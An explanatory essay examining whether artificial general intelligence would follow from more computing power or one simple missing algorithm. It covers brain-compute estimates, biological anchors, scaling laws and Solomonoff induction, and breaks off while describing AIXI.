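# Is general AI easy once hardware or algorithms improve, and is intelligence defined well enough to say?

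## The two claims and what "easy" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, unlike a program that can only play chess. Some people think building it is fundamentally easy. One group thinks computers only have to become powerful enough, and that known or easily found methods will then be sufficient (the hardware claim). Another thinks human-level AI requires only one more method, probably a simple one (the algorithm claim). Critics answer that "intelligence" has no clear meaning, so nobody can say what AGI developers are trying to build or tell when they have built it (the definition objection).

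The critics and the optimists contradict each other less than it seems. Someone can expect machines to do most office work within a few years even if they think the word "intelligence" is hopelessly ill-defined. Someone who thinks it is perfectly well defined may still expect no machine to have intelligence for centuries.

Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, made the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. The term spread separately, after Shane Legg suggested it around 2002 to his former employer, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who needed a title for a book he was editing. Goertzel tells this story in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, where he also concedes much of the critics' case by saying that no real system will ever be totally general and that "intelligence" is poorly defined.

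### The arguments, premise by premise

The hardware claim runs like this:

1. The human brain is a physical system that does a finite amount of computation.
2. Computers will match that amount.
3. On a computer that powerful, methods that people already know, or will easily find, are enough for human-level performance.
4. So human-level AI will come.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, outlined a case of this kind for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. He compared estimates of the brain's processing power, asked when hardware would reach them, and proposed to get the software by building from the bottom up, as biological brains do. Many other predictions omit the step about methods. The forum post *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI* collects several and objects that they rarely show why a computer with the speed or memory of a brain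 would suddenly turn into an AI. In 1977, the roboticist Hans Moravec mentioned software, but only to suppose that it "keeps pace".

The algorithm claim shares the starting point and puts the weight elsewhere:

1. The brain is a physical system, and some procedure running in it produces intelligence.
2. Present machines lack that procedure or any equivalent, but it is probably simple enough for people to find.
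3. Computers that can run it exist already or soon will.
4. So human-level AI will come once somebody finds it.

The philosopher David Chalmers is closer to this version, though he does not claim that the missing piece is simple. In *The Singularity* (2010), he called software the biggest bottleneck and wrote that "no-one has come close" to finding the right algorithms. He also defended the premise that both claims share. He argued that every organ of the body appears to be a machine, in the sense of law-governed parts interacting in a law-governed way, and he saw no good evidence that the brain is an exception. The physicist Roger Penrose partly disagrees. He thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes. If that is right, Penrose's objection could rule out "computation"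 in the premise without defeating the conclusion.

Other philosophers, John Searle among them, object that a machine could copy all of a person's behavior and still understand nothing. Chalmers set this aside by stipulating that, for his argument, intelligence is a matter of behavior alone. It's a reasonable move, but it is a choice about what the word means, and the critics think such choices are where the trouble starts. Their argument is short:

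1. People can aim at a goal, and recognize that they have reached it, only if somebody has specified it.
2. Nobody has specified intelligence.
3. So claims that AGI is near, far off or already here are empty, or at least nobody can test them.

Demanding a specification is ordinary engineering practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the development of trustworthy systems as defining the system's purpose, then building it, then checking that it works as specified. The founders of AI accepted a similar order, in which the description comes before the machine. Their 1955 proposal for a summer workshop, which *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes, rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it".

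The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that intelligence is "a meaningless concept in and of itself", a line that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes. The psychologist Edwin Boring famously defined intelligence as what the tests test. After one of Chalmers's talks, a 2009 post on the blog Rationally Speaking complained that he refused to define AI or the two higher grades of it that his argument needs. His printed version does define all three, but it defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and a critic will say that this still leaves "intelligent" undefined.

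*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks against several families of definition. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on psychological profile or efficiency at learning new skills. Under a definition based on economic effect, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing labor. One author did all the scoring, with no second rater, but the differences are hard to attribute to careless scoring because the definitions measure different things.

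The specification premise is weaker than it looks, though, because evolution produced human intelligence without a goal or anyone to specify one. The critics have a stronger argument about recognition. Without a specification, people may build something remarkable and never agree on whether it is what they meant to build.

### Compute, training and loss

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, such as the one for long division. The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the speed of the machine. To find a name in a sorted list of a million, a computer can read from the top, which may take a million checks. It can also check the middle name, discard the half that can't contain the target, and repeat, which takes about twenty checks. Buying chips fast enough to make up that difference would cost more than switching to the better algorithm.

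Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 3.1 times 2.7. Writers often confuse this total with FLOP/s, the number of operations a machine performs per second. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, relays an estimate that the largest training runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. The Japanese K computer, among the fastest machines in the world around 2012, managed about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10¹⁰ seconds, or a little over three hundred years.

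Most modern AI systems get their abilities through training. A model is in effect an enormous formula full of adjustable numbers. The training program gives it an example, measures the error in its output, called the loss, and changes every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It repeats this a huge number of times. For a language model that predicts the next word, the usual loss on one word is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is about 4.6 if p was 1/100, about 0.69 if p was 1/2, and zero if p was 1.

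This bears on the definition objection. Every training run has an exact target, a lower loss, but writing down the formula for the loss doesn't show that a low enough loss amounts to intelligence or produces it. To find out what a trained model can do, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The scoring rule is also exact, but it doesn't settle whether a high score means the model is intelligent.

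Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People use the name loosely for the growth of computing power in general, and the hardware claim used to rest mostly on it. One prediction from 1994, which *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI* quotes, was based on the brain having a million times the raw power of the computers of the day. A million is about twenty doublings, which take forty years at two years each, so the prediction was for 2034. The arithmetic is correct, but it only estimates when the hardware would be ready, not when anyone would write the program.

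### Four meanings of "easy"

When people say that AGI is easy, they can mean at least four things.

- It is simple in principle. Somebody could write the whole recipe down in a few pages, whatever it would cost to follow.
- Only engineering remains. People understand how the thing would work and could list the jobs left to do. Simulating a scanned brain neuron by neuron would be easy in this sense if neuroscientists already knew which details to copy.
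- It will come without a further discovery. More of what present methods consume, chiefly compute and data, will bring it, even if nobody can explain beforehand how the finished system will work.
- It will come soon and cheaply.

The hardware claim, in its strongest form, is that AGI needs no further discovery. The algorithm claim is that AGI does need a further discovery, but a simple one. So two people can both call AGI easy while disagreeing about whether a discovery is still needed.

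Neither claim implies a date. Getting from "no discovery needed" to "soon" also requires knowing how much compute the job takes and how fast the supply grows. Getting from "simple" to "soon" requires assuming that people find simple things quickly, and often they don't. Natural selection can be explained in a paragraph, but biologists did without the idea until the nineteenth century. Chalmers, for example, treated possibility and timing separately. He thought human-level AI was very probably possible and gave it a somewhat better than even chance of arriving before 2100, but in 2010 he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

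"Easy" can also mean easy for people or easy for machines. Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), traces much misplaced optimism to the assumption that the same things are easy or hard for both. Moravec had observed that it is comparatively easy to get adult-level scores on intelligence tests out of a computer, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People do not notice how much work goes into seeing and walking, so they leave it out when they estimate how hard AI will be.

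A plan to make AI by rerunning evolution is the clearest case of something that is easy in one sense and hard in another. The plan is short and requires no theory of intelligence. It is to simulate a population of creatures with nervous systems, copy the successful ones with small random changes, and repeat. If evolution produced intelligence once, perhaps it will do so again.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, worked out the bill. They put the number of neurons alive at any one time at about 10²⁵: 10²⁴ for the insects, and ten times that once everything else is in. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second of the neuron's life. To get through a billion years of this in one year of computer time would then take

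10²⁵ neurons × 10³ FLOP/s × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s.

The estimated speed required ranges from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how much detail the neurons need. The K computer ran at 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were then getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years, a rate at which reaching the bottom of the range would take a century and the top nearly two. The growth of AI training since then has not narrowed the gap much. A year at even the lowest speed comes to about 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP, some three trillion times the 10²⁶ FLOP of the largest training runs of 2025.

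These figures are for a faithful rerun of evolution, which no sensible engineer would attempt, because much of natural selection acted on immune systems and other traits unrelated to thinking. Shulman and Bostrom expect that engineers could save many orders of magnitude by selecting for intelligence directly, but they could not say how many; 5, 10 and 25 all seemed possible to them. The plan would be feasible with a saving of 25 orders of magnitude but not with 5. Selecting directly also requires a rule that scores each creature for intelligence. Evolution produced intelligence without such a rule, but also without the savings. To write the rule, engineers would have to specify what intelligence is, which critics say nobody has done.

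The plan also depends on the evolution of intelligence on Earth not having been a fluke. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them, so the fact that it happened here cannot show that it was likely. Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that avoids this problem. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) highlights one kind, the traits related to intelligence in octopuses, crows and elephants, whose lineages did not have to produce human observers. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the problem weakens the argument from evolution, but not severely. On some ways of reasoning about such evidence, though, intelligence could still be extraordinarily hard to evolve.

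### What the dispute means for warnings of catastrophe

Gubrud warned in a 1997 paper that AGI and nanotechnology could set off an arms race that left less and less time to notice a threat and decide what to do about it. Chalmers also listed the end of the human race among the dangers of machines that design better machines. People with this worry read "easy" as a claim about how much warning they will get.

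The two claims differ in how much warning we would have before AGI arrives. If only compute is missing, we should be able to see AGI coming some time in advance from chip orders and the size of training runs. If one simple algorithm is missing, someone could find it in any month, and data centers may already have the computers to run it. That would give us less warning, and probably no outward sign beforehand.

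The definition objection could weaken the warning in a different way. If "AGI" has no definite meaning, then "AGI is close" may be a warning about nothing, and there is no agreed point at which a law or treaty triggered by AGI's arrival would take effect. The research institute AI Now has called AGI "purely a marketing term", a description *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) repeats, and on that reading the warnings might even work as advertising. But the objection applies only to claims that depend on the word. Aguilera Briones, who argues forcefully against using the term in announcements and legal triggers, exempts research on how systems behave and what risks they carry, because that research doesn't need the label. Chalmers had already restated his own argument in terms of specific abilities, such as programming, instead of intelligence. A warning that machines may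 soon write better programs than any person, including the programs for their own successors, makes sense even if no one can define AGI.

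## The case that enough computing power brings human-level AI

People have argued in two ways that enough computing power will bring human-level AI. From the 1970s on, they estimated how much calculation a brain does and when computers would match it. More recently, they have pointed to methods that already work and keep improving as compute grows. The older argument is easier to check because the dates it predicted have nearly arrived.

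### Matching the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it fairly well, and robot builders had already written programs that do a similar job. His estimate has four steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibers. Each carries a signal about an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. That makes ten million detections a second.
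2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions per detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
4. Matching the brain therefore takes 100,000 × 1,000 = 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

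Moravec checked his total in two ways. The first used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions on each, so Deep Blue was equivalent to roughly 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that fraction, and a third or a three-thousandth would be about as plausible. The second check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, which is about the ratio computers had kept to for decades.

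The risky step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the brain. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections, and Anders Sandberg raised some in the same exchange. He wrote that the retina is thin and highly optimized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more. He also preferred to scale by number of neurons, and the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's total was too small, which looks like a slip, because a smaller multiplier gives a smaller total. His separate estimate, based on the signals passing between columns of cortex, was 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's.

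Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so volume is a better guide than neuron count. He conceded that the retina might do more or less calculation per cubic centimeter than the rest of the brain.

That leaves an uncertainty of perhaps a factor of a hundred in either direction. If computing power doubles every one to two years, a factor of a hundred shifts the predicted date by only seven to thirteen years. The best feature of the hardware argument is that even a crude estimate of the brain's computing power gives a usable date for the hardware, as long as growth stays exponential.

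Moravec expected human-like machines to become economical in the 2020s. The largest supercomputers of 1998 already reached a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to use one to imitate a single person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

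The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had relied on the same hardware trend in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also expected the software to take many false starts, so he thought the machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Critics often leave this out and present his forecast as an extrapolation from hardware alone.

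Vinge also recorded wide disagreement among experts at a 1992 workshop. Most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons do far more than people assume, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, he thought, hardware growth might stall before matching the brain, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complicated chips.

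The most careful estimate came much later. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He compared four methods:

- working out what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does
- scaling up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did
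- using the brain's energy budget and the laws of physics to set an upper bound
- using the rate at which the brain's parts exchange information

Carlsmith gave most weight to estimates based on the brain's mechanisms. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, which makes 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. If reproducing a signal's effect takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the range Carlsmith found plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

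Both judgments depend on having the right software, which Carlsmith said may be very hard to create. He also stressed that his figures estimate how much compute would be enough. The minimum may be much lower, since a machine need not work the way a brain does.

By this standard, Moravec's forecast for processing speed has done well. Carlsmith noted that the V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, managed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The match is loose because instructions and FLOP are different units. The price was also ten times Moravec's target, but his forecast allowed until 2030. His forecast for memory has done much worse. He specified 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes, and even the H100, a later chip that AI companies bought in large numbers, has 80 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of that.

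### A lifetime of computation

A computer as fast as a brain could run a mind, but somebody has to produce the mind first. Modern AI systems are produced by training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a program that recognizes images. It uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to process a picture, while its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much. Moravec had already expected manufacturers to do the learning once, on big computers at the factory, and copy the results into many cheaper robots.

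The natural comparison for training is a human upbringing. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made this one of several starting points for a forecast. A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to go from birth to peak productivity. With Carlsmith's figure for the brain, that comes to

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

In mid-2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 is a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. If Carlsmith is right about the brain, training it took about 500 times as much calculation as a human brain does in three decades. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million hours of H100 time and cost $490 million, or about two dollars per chip-hour, though it warns that its figures depend on vague public statements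 by xAI. Dividing the FLOP by the hours gives an average of about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, which is more than half of what Carlsmith considers probably enough for a brain.

This counts against the simplest version of the hardware claim, that a mind should appear roughly when a machine has done as much calculation as a person. Grok 4 did well on difficult examinations, but it could not join a company and learn the job over several months, as an ordinary adult can. Uncertainty about how much the brain computes is unlikely to change this conclusion. Across Carlsmith's plausible range, a lifetime of brain activity amounts to between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than Grok 4's training run used. The brain would have to do more than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a lifetime to match that training run, which Carlsmith doesn't rule out but considers unlikely.

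But the comparison shows only that compute on the scale of one lifetime was not enough with the methods xAI used, so more compute could still help. Cotra had expected this shortfall. Machines learn from far more experience than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, went through some 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also have a head start from evolution, such as a feel for faces, the edges of objects or the structure of language. For reasons like these, Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by a thousand, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary, and gave the approach only a 5 percent chance of being right.

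Her other starting points require far more computing power. She was forecasting "transformative" AI, which is not quite the same as AGI and which she defined as able to raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to roughly 30 percent. She gave most of the weight to neural networks (models built from many simple connected units) that run on about ten times as much computing power as a brain. The computing power needed to train such a network depends on how long it has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but a model learning to run a research project might need months of simulated work for each round of feedback, and it would need an enormous number of rounds.

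| What the estimate is based on | Median FLOP for training | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, times a thousand | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| A brain-scale network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| A brain-scale network with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra put another 30 percent on networks that get feedback after hours or days, 10 percent on an estimate based on the size of the human genome, and the last 10 percent on all of these being too low. The evolution figure comes from multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds of animal history by 10²⁵ FLOP per second, mostly in creatures like worms. It falls inside the very wide range Shulman and Bostrom had calculated for rerunning evolution. Cotra used it mainly as a ceiling, because she thought it about 90 percent likely that this much compute or less would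 be enough, even with the methods of 2020.

Grok 4's training compute is within a factor of two of the figure in the top row, but 20,000 times smaller than the 10³¹ FLOP in the second. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a pace that would close the gap to 10³¹ in about six years. Paying for that much compute would be harder. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year. If that continues and nobody finds a more efficient way to train, a single run of 10³¹ FLOP in the early 2030s would cost some $800 billion. The evolution figure would be out of reach for decades even if the fivefold growth continued.

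Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for human-level AI, and Cotra allowed for this. Her model, described in *Draft report on AI timelines*, compares the compute required in each future year, given better algorithms, with the compute companies can afford that year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relays a 2025 review by John Crox, who used later data and found that she had underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. Effective compute counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware. If her estimates of the effective compute required are right, that error made her dates too late.

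Cotra had another reason to doubt the low figures. Training AlphaStar cost only about $1 million, and rich companies could easily have spent a thousand times that. If a somewhat larger run would produce transformative AI, she argued, somebody should have done it already, or at least have made a lot of money on the way. This was a fair argument in 2020, but it depended on companies recognizing the opportunity. They were later willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model, which suggests that they had not fully recognized it in 2020.

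### Scaling methods that already work

The newer argument doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), gave the best-known version in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that over seventy years, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress stopped, and a rival overtook them with a general method that could use more computation, by searching through more possibilities or by learning from more data. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because it suggests that much of the researchers' clever work was unnecessary.

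Moravec had reported the same pattern two decades earlier. Chess programs had reached the top level of play with "a handful of good ideas" and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore, and Deep Blue's builders did not design it to think like a person. Programs that read printed text followed the same pattern. At 10 MIPS, the good ones relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs that learned the shapes from examples replaced them.

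The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected within days that Sutton had left out much of the human ingenuity involved. For instance, the designers of the networks that transformed computer vision structured them to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks is right, so although Sutton's history is good evidence about which kind of method works best as computing power grows, it isn't evidence that existing methods will reach human-level AI. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton himself doubted that language models will, because they learn from what people have written and not from the consequences of their own actions.

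Scaling laws made the argument quantitative. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential set in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind followed with *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which they trained over 400 models and fitted this formula:

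L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7.

L is the loss, averaged over the tokens the model has to predict. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because the preceding text doesn't always determine the next word. The other two terms are the added loss from using a finite model and finite data.

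Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, it gives

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the second model needs a hundred times as much as the first, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP compared with 6 × 10²³. This halves the part of the loss that training can remove, from about 0.25 to 0.12. The typical probability assigned to the correct next token rises from 14 percent to 16 percent.

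The difference of two percentage points is hard to interpret. Most tokens in a text are either easy or unpredictable whatever the model knows, so a small change in the average could hide a large change on the few tokens that depend on following an argument, or very little change. The formula predicts error on text, but it doesn't predict whether a model with a loss of 1.81 can prove theorems or run a business. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, say that how compute translates into capabilities is a hard question. They find scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range but note cases where simple ones break down. If effective compute keeps growing exponentially, they consider anything from linear to exponential growth in ability possible.

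Researchers have also had to revise the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most additional compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow about equally, which meant that the largest models of the day were too big for the amount of text used to train them. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and a better 1.94 for Chinchilla, which used nearly the same compute, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

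Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), reconstructed the data behind the formula and found that the published constants fit it poorly. Their refit raises the irreducible loss from 1.69 to about 1.82. With the new constants, the tenfold increase in both parameters and data lowers the loss from about 1.97 to 1.89, which is a smaller gain than the published constants give and leaves less room for further improvement. The two versions give similar results for models of the size people had trained, but they differ most at much larger scales, where the hardware claim needs the law to hold. Both versions also describe only one stage of training. Neither covers training by reward on problems with checkable answers or letting models work for longer before they answer, which developers now do as well.

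Scaling laws strengthened the hardware claim by giving developers a reason to expect a measurable improvement from spending more on computing, even without new ideas. Estimates of the brain's computing power could not do this. No one has yet proven that this improvement leads to AGI.

### Hardware does not write software

The standard criticism of these arguments is that they don't show how better hardware would lead to the necessary software. Moravec assumed in 1977 that software would keep pace, but *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI* argues that this assumption doesn't fill the gap. Comparing the progress of hardware and software requires a common scale, and the post questions whether the game StarCraft II or the spreadsheet Excel 2003 could be placed on a scale of computer chips. It argues that anyone who thinks software matters should try to model its progress.

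John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, objected to Moravec's argument as soon as he made it. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence "with even a billion times the present processing power". AI laboratories then worked with machines of about 1 MIPS. A billion times that is 10¹⁵ instructions a second, which is within a factor of two of what each of Grok 4's chips averaged. Such hardware can now be rented by the hour, but the systems that run on it do not use the programs of 1976, so McCarthy seems to have been right on the narrow point that more processing power did not guarantee success with the ideas of his day.

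Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made a related criticism of Cotra in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), in a dispute that *Biological Anchors* reviews. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. A machine that works differently from the brain uses resources differently, so we can infer little about how much power or computation it needs from how much the brain uses. He expected AGI to come from methods that nobody had yet found, and saw no way to estimate from biology how much computation they would need.

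I think this is a strong objection to using the estimates as a date and a weaker one to using them as a limit.

The human brain's 20 watts is no guide to how much power an AGI will use, but if Cotra's estimate is about right, evolution needed 10⁴¹ FLOP to produce intelligence without an engineer. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended Cotra's report along these lines, as a way to bound the answer rather than pinpoint it. But the bound is very loose. A ceiling 200 trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4 is compatible with AGI arriving next year or next century.

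Hanson made a more specific objection to Moravec, who had argued that AI stagnated from 1960 to 1990 because researchers' computers stayed at about 1 MIPS, and that it revived when the computers sped up. Hanson replied that many researchers had avoided the fields Moravec cited, such as chess and speech recognition, because they thought computing speed was the bottleneck there. They had chosen problems where they thought the bottleneck was the amount of knowledge in the program. Progress in the first group could follow hardware closely without implying anything about progress in the second.

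Moravec answered that these researchers had misjudged their own problems. He said they had tried to reproduce only the conscious part of human thought, when most of what people do intelligently is unconscious and requires enormous amounts of calculation and knowledge. Language models have since given his view some support, because they acquire a great deal of knowledge through large-scale training on text, without anyone entering it by hand.

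The best reply to the criticism as a whole is that more computing power makes the right software easier to find. One commenter under the LessWrong post argued that if hardware had stayed at the level of the 1970s, even someone who thought of the right algorithm probably couldn't have experimented with it, because it would have needed too much computation. A researcher in 1990 could have written the program for ResNet-152 but would never have learned that it worked, because its 10¹⁹ FLOP of training would have taken about 300,000 years on a 1 MIPS workstation, counting one instruction as one FLOP. At the average speed of one of Grok 4's chips, the same training takes about five hours.

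Training is itself a search for software. In Carlsmith's words, it turns computation and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". Finding better training methods also takes a great deal of compute. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It also estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that GPT-5's development as a whole, including experiments, probably used more.

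But cheaper experiments help only if the number required is manageable. Moravec assumed it was, because evolution had used no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments" and engineers had already covered much of the same ground. When Hanson pressed him, he worked through a toy model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach AGI in year 20, when their machines reach 100 million MIPS. If the funder instead dismisses all but ten researchers and spends the savings on supercomputers for them, the hardware is ready in year 14. Moravec didn't believe the ten would succeed by then, because many of the contributions depend on luck and so few people could not do enough trial and error in the time.

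That answer weakens the hardware claim. If ten people with sufficient computers would fail for lack of ideas, then AGI does need further discoveries, and compute matters because it makes them easier to find. McCarthy had started from the opposite view and reached nearly the same position. He believed that the computers of 1976 could already achieve human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, but he allowed that the shortest path to it might include Moravec's million-fold increase in power.

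## The case that one missing algorithm would be enough

McCarthy's belief that a good enough program could have made the computers of 1976 intelligent is a bold form of the algorithm claim. John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, holds a modern version. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, around the time he founded the AGI company Keen Technologies, he guessed that the code for AGI will run to a few tens of thousands of lines. One person could write that much, whereas a web browser or an operating system takes millions of lines. He also guessed that fewer than six key insights are missing, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope.

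Carmack doesn't claim to know what the insights are. The arguments that such a short program could exist are based on a mathematical theory of ideal agents, the size of the human genome and the anatomy of the brain.

### A short program that needs unlimited compute

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. So do the first million binary digits of π, although they look random. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

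In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff used this idea to design an ideal predictor. To predict the next bit of a sequence, it takes every program whose output begins with the bits seen so far, gives each a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, and adds up the weights behind each possible next bit. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it eventually converges to the correct predictions on every computable pattern, and notes that this isn't very hard to achieve in theory. Solomonoff also proved that the expected total of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities, over an infinite future, is at most about 0.35 × K plus a constant, where K is the complexity of whatever produces the sequence. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 350 plus the constant.

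An agent also has to act. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extended Solomonoff's method to actions and called the result AIXI. It works like this:

1. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's goal is the largest total reward up to some future date.
2. List every program that could be the environment. Strike out those that would have produced different observations or rewards so far.
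3. Give each remaining program q a weight of 2^−ℓ(q).
4. For every policy p, meaning every rule for choosing actions, work out the future reward V(p, q) that it would earn in each remaining environment. Then add up 2^−ℓ(q) × V(p, q) over all of them.
5. Take the next action of the policy with the highest sum, and start again.

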